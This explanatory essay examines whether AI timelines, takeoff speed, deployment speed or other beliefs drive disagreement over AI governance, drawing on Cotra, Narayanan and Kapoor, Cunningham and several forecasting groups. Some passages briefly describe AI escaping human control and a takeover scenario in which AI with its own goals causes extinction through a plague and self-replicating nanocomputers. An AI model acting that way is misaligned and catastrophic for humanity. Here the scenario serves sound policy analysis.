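# Do AI timelines or other beliefs drive disagreement over AI governance?

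## The question and the terms it uses

AI governance is the attempt by governments, companies and international bodies to shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. A *governance proposal* is a rule, institution or agreement meant to do this, such as mandatory audits, licensing or a slowdown. The people who work on these proposals disagree about nearly all of them. They also disagree, sometimes by decades, about when AI will match human workers or remake the economy, and some think this explains most of their disagreement about governance. Others give as much weight to beliefs about how quickly firms and households will adopt AI, how competent governments are or how dangerous AI is, or to differences in values.

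Mandatory outside audits of frontier developers (the few companies that build the most capable models) are a convenient first case because a voluntary version already exists. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence that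 METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. Under a mandatory audit law, the company could not refuse to admit auditors, and it might also lose the right to decide what the public reads afterwards.

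Suppose one adviser to a legislature favours such a law and another opposes it. The first expects AI that can do nearly all office work by 2028 and wants auditors inside the companies before then. If the second expects it around 2050 and thinks a law written now would regulate the wrong machines, they disagree about dates. But the second adviser could accept 2028 and still oppose the law. She may expect hospitals, banks and ministries to take fifteen years to put the new systems to work, which would give ordinary regulators time to cope. She may doubt that the state can hire anyone able to read a training log. She may think the systems are not very dangerous, or that they are dangerous but delay would do more harm, for instance by making medicines arrive late. Her opposition alone doesn't show which of these reasons she holds, so the first adviser may argue with her about dates even though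 she already accepts 2028.

### Dates, speeds and capacities

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) here means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The two could arrive years apart, because AGI is defined by what AI can do and transformative AI by its effect on the world.

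Other writers use "AGI" differently. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity (The Free Press Journal, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). A system could meet OpenAI's definition and fail Hassabis's test, so a date for AGI means little unless one knows which definition it uses.

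A *timeline* is a person's probability distribution over the date at which a named milestone is reached. People usually quote only the median, the year by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached, which leaves out how widely their probability is spread. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast a milestone they call the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Halstead gave it a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His median therefore falls before 2030, but he left a 20% chance that the milestone comes after January 2035 or never. Someone designing a rule to last twenty years might care more about that 20% than about the median.

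People's timelines differ in the milestone they refer to as much as in the date. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the AI commentator Zvi, lists several meanings of "timelines", including the time until a system has some capability, until it affects the physical world, and until a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. An audit law has to work before the point of no return, while a retraining scheme for office workers has to work before employers start replacing them, which may happen earlier or later.

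*Takeoff speed* is how fast the world changes, or AI improves, once AGI exists. Some forecasters measure it from an earlier point. The AI Futures Project, which includes Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, models takeoff from the Automated Coder onwards. *Diffusion*, or deployment, is the spread of a technology into use across firms, governments and households. It can lag far behind invention.

*Governance capacity* is the ability of governments and other bodies to understand AI, adopt rules in time, enforce them and coordinate with one another. *Lead time* is the time between proposing a rule and enforcing it. Expecting AGI soon does not by itself commit anyone to supporting regulation. An adviser who expects AGI in two years might oppose an audit law as useless if they also expect a lead time of four years.

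### Four kinds of proposal

Governance proposals differ in what they demand and from whom, and it helps to sort them by that.

Transparency rules and audits require a developer to provide information by publishing test results, reporting accidents or letting outsiders inspect its work, but they don't restrict what it builds.

Resilience measures help society absorb harm. People other than AI developers do most of the work, and the measures can help even if AI development continues. In December 2026, for example, the US government and companies including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. Zvi, in *AI #197*, links the appeal to recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity.

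Licensing requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases certain kinds of model. Limits on access allow it to offer some capabilities only to approved users. Other proposals would slow or pause AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary global slowdown in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed.

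Real policy packages mix the four kinds. Anthropic's commitment to slow the pace of progress, for example, includes an audit by embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners working inside the company. The distinction is still important for any claim about timelines, because the same belief affects the case for some kinds more than others. An audit requirement does little harm if AGI turns out to be forty years away, but a two-year pause might do a lot, and its supporters have to explain why it should happen now. Timelines therefore probably matter more for pauses than for audits, but a survey question about "AI regulation" in general cannot show whether they do.

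### Three meanings of "mainly drives"

The claim that timelines mainly drive disagreement over AI governance could mean that differences in timelines account for most of the spread of opinion in some population. In that case, you could predict most people's positions from when they expect AGI. The natural tool for testing this is a *variance decomposition*, which divides the spread in a set of forecasts among its sources. The result applies only to the group measured and can differ for another group.

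The claim could also mean that if people's timelines changed, their positions would change too. A *crux* is a belief that, if changed, would change the person's conclusion. Researchers look for cruxes with *conditional forecasts*, which are probabilities that a person gives on the assumption that some other event happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* warns that a conditional forecast does not show whether one event causes the other. Forecasters might give disaster a higher probability if Congress passes an audit law simply because a frightening year makes both more likely.

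Two quantities summarise conditional forecasts. The *value of information* of a question is how far a person expects its answer to move their own forecast. The *value of discrimination* is how far the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another at 40%, and both see a 50% chance that AGI arrives before 2030. Their forecasts would rise to 16% and 46% if it did, and fall to 4% and 34% if it did not. The question then has a value of information of six points for each of them, but its value of discrimination is zero because the gap stays at 30 points either way.

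The last meaning is the simplest. Timelines may be the reason people give when someone asks them why they hold a position.

A belief can predict people's votes without causing them. Suppose five people from safety charities and five from trade associations sit on a committee voting on mandatory audits. The charity people expect AGI by 2030 and vote yes, while the trade people expect it in 2050 and vote no, so timelines predict every vote. But the charity people want audits because they distrust companies to report their own failures, and the trade people oppose them because they think the auditing agency would be incompetent. Swapping the two groups' timelines would not change any votes. If asked for their reasons, the charity people would say that AGI is close, because that argument gets them a hearing, while the trade people would give their actual reason, their doubts about the agency.

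Now take a second committee, whose ten members all expect AGI in 2029 and must vote on a pause. Six vote yes because they think AI is likely to escape human control, and four vote no because they think it unlikely. When asked for a reason, all ten talk about this danger. But the six would stop supporting the pause if they came to believe AGI would arrive in 2060. Timelines are therefore a crux for six of the ten members, even though they explain none of the disagreement, since all ten have the same timeline.

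In actual cases, it can be hard to tell whether timelines are a crux. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if AI that can take over AI research is coming in 2027, a pause or substantial slowdown is incredibly urgent, ideally an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. The dates seem to be a crux here, but they may have raised the urgency of a view the group's members already held. Before August, when its forecast dates were later, the group had already published a long-term plan and a post on domestic regulation.

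Hassabis expects AGI, on his own demanding definition, in about 2028 or 2029, and in the same profile he says that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". His case also shows why stated reasons should be interpreted carefully. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. When speakers choose how to talk about dates partly for political effect, a correlation between stated timelines and policy views would arise at least partly because policy views influence the timelines people state.

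### How far apart the forecasts are

Two groups that follow the field closely gave dates in 2026 that are roughly two decades apart. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The AI Futures Project revised its own dates in November. The table also includes the forecasting platform Metaculus and AI Impacts' survey of machine-learning researchers, which Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes.

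| Forecasters | When they answered | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Futures authors (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
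| AI Futures authors (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, on the same assumption |
| Metaculus users | Mid-2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 |
| Metaculus users | Mid-2026 | "General" AI | November 2030 |
| Published researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| Published researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | All occupations automatable | 50% by 2098 |

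The panel's AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year 2050 applies only if they do. Dropping the condition pushes the date back: 80% of one half is 40%, so on a rough reckoning the experts' even-odds year lies in the late 2050s. (Rough, because the two medians need not belong to the same person.)

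The AI Futures milestones are no easier to reach than the panel's. A Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the best human researchers and no AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which requires more skill than the panel's 90th percentile. Differences in definition therefore explain little of the gap between the two groups, although the panel's conditions on cost, sale and agreement must explain some of it.

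Timing also explains some of the difference, because the panel answered before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which AI Futures calls the biggest single source of its revision. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. That is a large change to base mainly on one report whose best evidence outsiders cannot see. In the group's own model, an acceleration of the size the group infers from METR's figures had less than a 4% chance, and the group has not settled why the model was wrong. Zvi thinks the revision is in the right direction but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

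Recent track records mildly favour the shorter dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This result covers forecasts over a year or two and may not apply to a question about 2050.

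The Metaculus dates are less certain than the table shows. For "weakly general" AI, the date is September 2027, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. In October 2025, the date for "general" AI in Anthony's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was June 2033, with a range from 2028 to 2045. Unlike the panel, that question requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The summary on Longterm Wiki adds robotic skills and high scores on two standard benchmarks to the requirements.

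The wording of a question can shift a forecast by half a century. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers' forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 56 years earlier than their forecast for the automation of every occupation, though the two sound nearly alike. The survey paper says the reason for such a large gap is unknown.

Forecasters also differ in what they assume about governance. In August the AI Futures Project admitted that it had been unclear about this, and decided that its forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. The panel's question does not include that assumption. Someone who expects governments to force a long pause should therefore give the panel a later date than she would give the AI Futures Project, even though her beliefs about the technology are the same in both cases.

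## The case that timelines drive most of the disagreement

Plenty of people expect AGI soon and worry little about it, so support for strong rules does not simply depend on how soon someone expects AGI. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, still thinks the dispute is mostly about timelines, and argues this in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The essay dates from the first months of 2026, since it seems to follow on from Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), published on 5 January, and Reed (2026) quoted it in *The Goodhart Singularity* on 7 May.

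### Short to AGI, long to everything else

Cotra writes that a decade ago, debates about whether AI might wipe out humanity often centred on whether AGI was more than a century away or could come within 20 years. Someone who expected it after 2115 had little reason to want rules in 2016. Today even people who are fairly relaxed about the risk of extinction expect AGI in five or ten years, or think it arrived a couple of months ago. AGI dates therefore no longer separate the worried from the unworried as they once did, but the two sides still disagree widely about how imminent the danger is and what to do about it.

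Cotra suspects that many unworried people expect AGI very soon but a very slow takeoff, meaning that AGI will take a very long time to change the world outside the AI companies. They might expect a machine that can do a scientist's job in 2030 and a perfectly recognisable world in 2060. If she is right, people still disagree about when a milestone will arrive, but that milestone comes after AGI.

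This is a suspicion, and Cotra cites no survey for it, but she gave an anecdote in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. At a panel discussion, the moderator defined AGI in a very demanding way. Some panellists expected it within five years, yet also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the ten years after that. When Cotra pressed them on the tension, they quickly backed off, asked what AGI really means, and said that in a way we already have it.

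The anecdote supports Cotra's diagnosis less well than it first seems, because the panellists did not expect AGI in the moderator's sense. She concedes in a footnote that, more generally, people with the very shortest timelines are disproportionately likely to mean a milder kind of AGI, which makes them seem to expect a slower takeoff than they do. Someone who expects a much better chatbot in 2031 and expert-level AI in 2060 has a long timeline to AGI and uses the word loosely. Timelines would still drive the dispute with this person, but the argument to have with them is about what AI will be able to do, not about takeoff.

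Others may never have considered the two beliefs together. Tom Cunningham had worked on the economics of AI for two years when he wrote *Taking AGI Literally* (2026), in which he admits that he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything humans can. He then concluded that this might happen and that, if it did, "things would go bananas".

### Years of progress per year

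Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined takeoff speed as the time it takes to get from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Cotra finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague to measure anything with, and prefers to look at AI's effects on the outside world, particularly on physical technology.

She measures progress against the average pace at which scientists and engineers have improved computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft over the last 20 years. Her number *r* is how many years of progress at that pace these fields would make in each calendar year if, in 2028, AI became able to do all the intellectual work of the people in them. An *r* of 1 would mean the pace had not changed, and an *r* of 100 would mean a century's worth of new technology every year.

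On the fast-takeoff view, AI that fully automates AI research sets off a feedback loop and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology barely improves during those months because the gains are in software. The new AI then takes only months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken humans centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. A century of progress in six months is an *r* of 200, and a century in a week is more than 5,000.

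The slow-takeoff view also has AI improving AI. The difference is that the loop gets going only once machines have automated the physical side of making AI as well, which takes longer, and outsiders would see physical signs of it before a fully automated scientist existed. Even so, the world becomes unrecognisable within a matter of years. (The name is confusing for newcomers, since a "slow" takeoff would still be much faster than the industrial revolution.)

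Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical of extinction risk expect no takeoff at all. They think automated science might speed up research modestly, or might only keep fields that would otherwise have stagnated moving at their old pace. Either way, *r* stays close to 1. Cotra herself, in Wiblin's *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (2026), sees a pretty good chance that by 2050 the world will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

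She could have used economic output instead, as several earlier models of takeoff did, but she thinks it adds complications her argument doesn't need. Physical technology also shows how a takeoff would feel to people outside the AI companies. A graph of AI's cognitive abilities might climb smoothly from 2026 to 2029 while a graph of physical technology stayed nearly flat and then shot up. A legislature that waits for visible changes in factories before it acts would get some warning in a slow takeoff but almost none in a fast one, so people who expect a fast takeoff have a reason to want auditors inside the companies early.

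### From one number to several policy views

Cotra claims that this one parameter underlies a huge range of disagreements, and she works through three.

Whether the first country to develop AGI would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to impose its will on everyone else, depends on *r*. If the country is six months ahead and *r* is 200, it gains a hundred years of weapons technology in that time, and its rival is in roughly the position of an army from 1926 facing one from today. If *r* is 1.5, it gains nine months' worth, which would be useful but hardly decisive.

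Cotra thinks AI systems with goals of their own could drive humanity extinct if they can easily develop a plague that kills everyone and then survive without people by moving themselves into self-replicating nanocomputers. If *r* is near 1, technology like that is far in the future. With a high *r*, AI would have the means to cause extinction, but two people who agree on *r* can still disagree entirely about whether it would have the motive.

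Her last question is whether to slow AI down. If the technology of 2100 is about to arrive, with the technology of 2200 close behind, an extra year or two to absorb the former would be very valuable. But if *r* is 1, a two-year pause mostly postpones two years of ordinary progress, including any new medicines.

These derivations work well for people with a low *r*. Someone who expects no takeoff has little reason to support either a pause or a crash programme to beat a rival country. For people with a high *r*, the derivations lead to opposite policies. A defence official who expects a six-month lead to be worth a century of weapons development has a very strong reason to race, while an official who fears losing control of the same systems has a very strong reason to stop. Someone's *r* is therefore a better guide to how much they think is at stake than to which policy they will support.

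Tom Reed's essay is a useful test, because he accepts that AI is starting to automate AI research but denies that a fast takeoff will follow. He thinks AI systems become good at whatever they can practise. They can practise coding because the internet is full of actual code, but for most other work the training data contains only writing about the task. Reed compares this to training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. He doubts that simulations can fill the gap, since an AI confined to a datacenter can't check its progress at a skill it has no real examples of. Some of the data, such as what customers will want, also doesn't exist until a product is on the market. So he expects superintelligence to depend on slow, expensive deployment across the economy.

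Reed therefore thinks the growing focus on automated AI research and on models that companies use only internally may well be misplaced. He would rather see holders of valuable data, including European industry, use the bargaining power they don't yet realise they have. This roughly fits Cotra's argument, since a different belief about takeoff produces different priorities despite little disagreement about when AI research will be automated. Reed is only one writer, though, and he calls his own claims bombastic and often flippant. He also thinks the world will almost certainly look nothing like normal in 50 years, so he is hardly one of Cotra's no-takeoff sceptics.

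Cotra's debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, also fits the pattern. They argue about *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI that could sustain itself and multiply if every human died. Cotra thinks it is nearly imminent, and her January essay calls it plausible within five to ten years. Lee thinks it may never happen. Self-sufficiency requires robots, mines and chip factories that run without people, so a person can expect AI to match every office worker by 2030 and still agree with Lee.

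People disagree less about nearer milestones than one might think. The team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario with a very fast takeoff, and the writers who see AI as a "normal technology" that will spread gradually are far apart on policy. But according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.

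### The simpler argument from planning

Timelines can also affect policy views more directly, and this argument doesn't depend on a theory of takeoff. Some measures take longer than others to take effect, so people with different timelines should rank them differently.

The relevant milestone is transformative AI. *Broad Timelines* points out that people want their plans to produce results before it arrives, and that plans that produce results later are likely to be badly disrupted. A measure that takes *L* years to come into force and would then do an amount of good *b* has an expected value of roughly *b* × (1 − *F*(*L*)), where *F*(*L*) is the probability that transformative AI arrives within *L* years.

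Two people can rank policies in opposite orders because they disagree about when transformative AI will arrive, even if they agree on everything else, including how dangerous AI is and how much to trust governments. Suppose both think a treaty would take eight years, a voluntary commitment by the leading developers would take six months, and the treaty would do twice as much good if it came in time. One of them gives transformative AI a 70% chance of arriving within eight years, so she values the treaty at 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and the commitment at nearly 1. The other puts the chance at 15%, so he values the treaty at 2 × 0.85 = 1.7 and prefers it to the commitment.

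The value of real strategies also depends on timelines. Policy work inside AI companies can matter even if AGI is a year or two away. Work on policy in China or in middle-sized powers matters more if AGI is at least a decade away. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds several examples. Helping candidates for state office or junior national office is worth more if transformative AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because the winners could have time to move up to more powerful offices. Building a community of AI safety researchers in China is also worth more if transformative AI arrives later, because the work will probably take a long time and China's attitude is more likely to matter then. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable if timelines are short.

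But ranking measures differently is a mild disagreement. The two people in the example would both vote for the treaty and the commitment, and differ only over which to work on first. The argument best describes people who already want to reduce the risks from AI but have limited money and staff. It explains much less about a trade association that opposes both measures.

Even within that group, timelines don't determine how people rank measures. Forethought thinks many strategies are useful across a range of timelines, and that research aimed at an early AGI builds a community that can turn to other problems if AGI comes late. People with different timelines can also agree on what to do first, because work for a late AGI can often wait. Someone with a median of 2045 might still choose to prepare for 2030 first, though this reasoning fails for anything that has to grow slowly, such as a political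 movement. And people with identical timelines can rank measures in opposite ways. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely may prepare for an unusually early AGI because they believe most of the danger lies there, while someone who thinks disaster is very likely may focus on a late AGI because they believe the world survives only in that case.

*Enough about AI timelines*, by the head of PauseAI US, a group that lobbies and protests for an indefinite pause on frontier models, goes further. It argues that most updates to timelines are irrelevant to the decisions of anyone with a strong intervention, and that a plan which changes with every new forecast is probably too finicky to be worth pursuing. This seems to be only a partial counterexample to the idea that pauses depend on timelines more than other proposals do, because the argument doesn't apply to all dates. The essay says people already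 know enough about timelines to act, which would not be true of someone who was sure AGI was 150 years away. So the date seems to matter as a threshold. Moving a forecast from 2032 to 2029 doesn't change the case for a pause, but moving it to 2175 might. The essay also grants that other proposals depend more on timelines than a pause does.

### Cunningham and the economists

Economists disagree about AI even more than AGI forecasters do, and Tom Cunningham attributes much of this to their assumptions about capabilities. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects more than a dozen forecasts. The table below gives six, by Daron Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, Goldman Sachs, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and the research group Epoch AI, whose model is GATE.

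| Forecast | Effect on growth | Main assumption about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | Adds up to 0.07 points a year | Affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | Adds 0.15 points a year | Firms eventually automate 23% of exposed tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Adds 0.68–1.3 points a year | Gains like those from electricity or computers, or a revised version of Acemoglu's method |
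| Goldman Sachs (2023) | Adds 1.5 points a year | AI handles tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point scale of difficulty |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | Growth reaches 18% a year | Full automation within 20 years |
| GATE (2025) | Growth reaches 30% a year by 2035 | Automation of most tasks within two decades |

In October 2025, Cunningham complained in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* that most academic forecasts assume no growth in capabilities. He thought Acemoglu, and Aghion and Bunel, were just extrapolating from what AI could already do. He knew of only two concrete economic forecasts for AGI, Korinek and Suh's and GATE, and both predict enormous effects. On this account, economists disagree about AI's effects mainly because they disagree about how fast capabilities will grow, and Acemoglu's forecast would be much closer to Korinek's if he assumed that AI would soon be able to do everything.

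Acemoglu's arithmetic allows a rough check of how much of the gap between his forecast and Korinek and Suh's comes from beliefs about AI capabilities. He takes 20% of US tasks as exposed to AI and assumes that firms can profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, which gives the 4.6% in the table. With average savings of 27% on labour costs, he gets a productivity gain of at most 0.71% over the decade. If AI could do every task and his other assumptions stayed the same, the exposed share would rise fivefold and the gain would be about 3.6% over ten years, still well under half a point a year. Getting a larger gain requires raising the 23%, which is partly a belief about costs and adoption. Even if firms automated every task at the same saving, the gain would be about 15% over the decade. Much better AI would presumably save more than 27% on each task, so this understates what capabilities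 could do. But Korinek and Suh reach 18% a year because in their model abundant machines replace scarce labour, and Acemoglu's formula, which is built for small changes, can't capture that. Capabilities therefore explain a good part of the gap, and the choice of model and beliefs about adoption explain some of the rest.

A model may not closely reflect its maker's beliefs. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, does not expect US growth to average 30% a year over the next ten years, and says his own timelines for growth like that are longer.

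Cunningham also reports that Metaculus users expected rapid progress in capabilities but fairly flat economic variables, which fits his account poorly. He suggests that a smooth median might hide expectations of dramatic change if forecasters are uncertain or disagree about capabilities. Still, the economists surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* also expected much more capable AI by 2030 and an economy close to its historical trend.

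Cunningham and Cotra both emphasise speed, but Cunningham means how quickly AI becomes able to do human work, while Cotra means how quickly physical technology advances once AI can do all of the scientists' thinking. If Cunningham's account were true of everyone, there would be hardly any of Cotra's no-takeoff sceptics, who accept that AI will have these capabilities and still expect little to change. Cunningham could be right about an economist who extrapolates from today's chatbots, and Cotra about an investor who expects AGI in 2029 and a normal decade afterwards. Cunningham's evidence also concerns growth and wages rather than governance, and an economist could move from Acemoglu's estimate to Korinek's without changing their opinion of mandatory audits.

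### Is the thesis true by definition?

Cotra's argument relies heavily on counting takeoff speed as a kind of timeline, and critics can object that this makes the thesis impossible to refute. Suppose an adviser accepts AGI in 2028 but opposes an audit law because she expects slow adoption. Cotra would count her as having a long timeline to a transformed world, though it would be natural to say that she agrees about timelines and disagrees about diffusion. Nearly any belief about AI can be redescribed this way. A person who thinks AI will never escape human control has an infinitely long timeline to loss of control, and one who distrusts regulators has a long timeline to competent regulation. If all of these count, the claim that timelines explain disagreement about the future is trivially true.

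The objection is especially strong because Cotra's *r* combines things that others separate. Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* distinguishes *capabilities takeoff*, how quickly AI improves around the time of AGI, from *impact takeoff*, how quickly its effects grow in some part of the world. He measures capabilities by the share of economic tasks that AI could readily automate, whether or not anyone has automated them. Impact depends much more on bottlenecks and on people's decisions about deployment. Cotra's *r* measures impact. Two people might both put *r* at 2, one because he thinks AI will never have brilliant ideas about batteries, the other because she expects planning authorities to block the battery plants. They don't seem to hold the same belief, and hers is partly a forecast about governance.

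In its analysis of views about AI and work, Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly groups the pace of AI progress with the barriers to adoption as one of two core disputes. The other is over how many jobs AI will create and how quickly, which is hard to describe as a disagreement about when AI will arrive.

The best reply to the objection is that Cotra's claim is a prediction and not just a definition. She names a quantity that one can ask people about without mentioning policy, and she predicts that their answers will correlate with their views on strategic advantage, extinction and slowing down. This could easily have been false, since people's views on those questions might have been unrelated to their views on the speed of physical technology. There is also some evidence that late milestones divide people sharply. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median date given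 for one such milestone was 2045 in a group worried about AI and 2450 in a group of sceptics.

The reply works only if the milestone is fixed beforehand. It could be "the year in which physical technology first advances by ten years in twelve months", but not "the year in which AI changes things enough to justify regulation", because the second already contains the policy view. A fair test would also measure beliefs about capabilities, adoption and regulation separately, to find out which of them produces a person's *r*. If *r* depended mostly on beliefs about adoption, it would be more accurate to say that diffusion drives the disagreement, whatever one calls the combined number. Cotra herself expects people who predict slower takeoffs to predict later dates for automated science too, so a test would need enough people who predict both an early date and a slow takeoff to separate the effects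 of the two beliefs.

It would be strong evidence against the thesis if this test were run on a few hundred people who work on AI policy, and those who gave the same *r* and the same AGI date were as divided over a pause as the whole group. It would also be strong evidence against it if good arguments moved people's *r* from 2 to 50 in an experiment but didn't change their votes. The thesis is most likely to fail among people who already expect a fast takeoff, since that belief gives some of them a reason to race and others a reason to stop.

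## The case that deployment speed matters more than the arrival date

Cotra would count anyone who expects AI to spread slowly as having a long timeline to a transformed world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the best-known people with that expectation, don't describe themselves that way. The two Princeton computer scientists argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI's big economic and social effects will take decades even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, because people still have to build products, change how they work and rewrite rules. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect its effects to be large.

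The speed of deployment could matter as much as the arrival date. Suppose an adviser expects AGI in 2045 and thinks hospitals and ministries will need thirty years to absorb it, which puts the main effects in 2075. If someone persuades her that AGI will arrive in 2030, the effects move to 2060. They also move to 2060 if she still expects AGI in 2045 but comes to think that hospitals and ministries need only fifteen years. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build the most capable systems without first learning from wide use of weaker ones, which would make the arrival date depend partly on the speed of deployment.

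### Four steps and what slows them

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path into use into four stages, which are invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use the methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread of use, as firms, habits and laws change to suit it). Other writers often use "diffusion" to cover the last two stages. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan applies the stages to AI coding. The language model is the invention, and an AI code editor is the innovation. In the adoption stage, early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. The diffusion stage is "extreme personalization", which presumably means that people have software written just for them.

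Their argument rests on the steps after invention, so it would hold even if their two points about invention were wrong. They suspect AI researchers of crowding around fashionable ideas, as when the field sidelined neural networks for decades. They also cite a study of over a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more.

Turning a method into a product takes a long time when mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars rely on a similar loop, in which better software drives in more places and collects better data for the next version. They have needed over two decades because they can't experiment freely with bad versions on public roads. Other products face milder versions of this problem. Much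 of what a company knows isn't written down, so an AI may have to learn it on the job, separately in each company, and privacy rules may stop a hospital from sharing the records it would learn from. Test scores don't reflect these difficulties. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth on the bar exam, but the exam mostly rewards knowledge of the law, while the tasks that would change the profession if AI could do them, such as preparing legal filings, have no set of correct answers to grade against.

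Even after a product exists, people are slow to adopt it where lives or liberty are at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier helped compile a list of about fifty applications that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores. Most used statistical techniques that are decades old. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows why caution makes sense. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly "predicting" what the doctor already knew.

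Institutions change the most slowly. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were in wide use, but the gains had not yet appeared in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned whole factories around the production line, which also meant hiring, training and managing people differently. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a later account of their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor give air traffic control as another example. It still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the consequences of failing to modernise are obvious.

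The steps also form a loop, because developers use what they learn from users to improve their methods. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside summary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, treats the need for lessons that can be learned only through actual use as the hallmark of a normal technology. If this is true of AI in general, slow deployment also delays new capabilities and is therefore one reason timelines are long.

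### From slow diffusion to resilience

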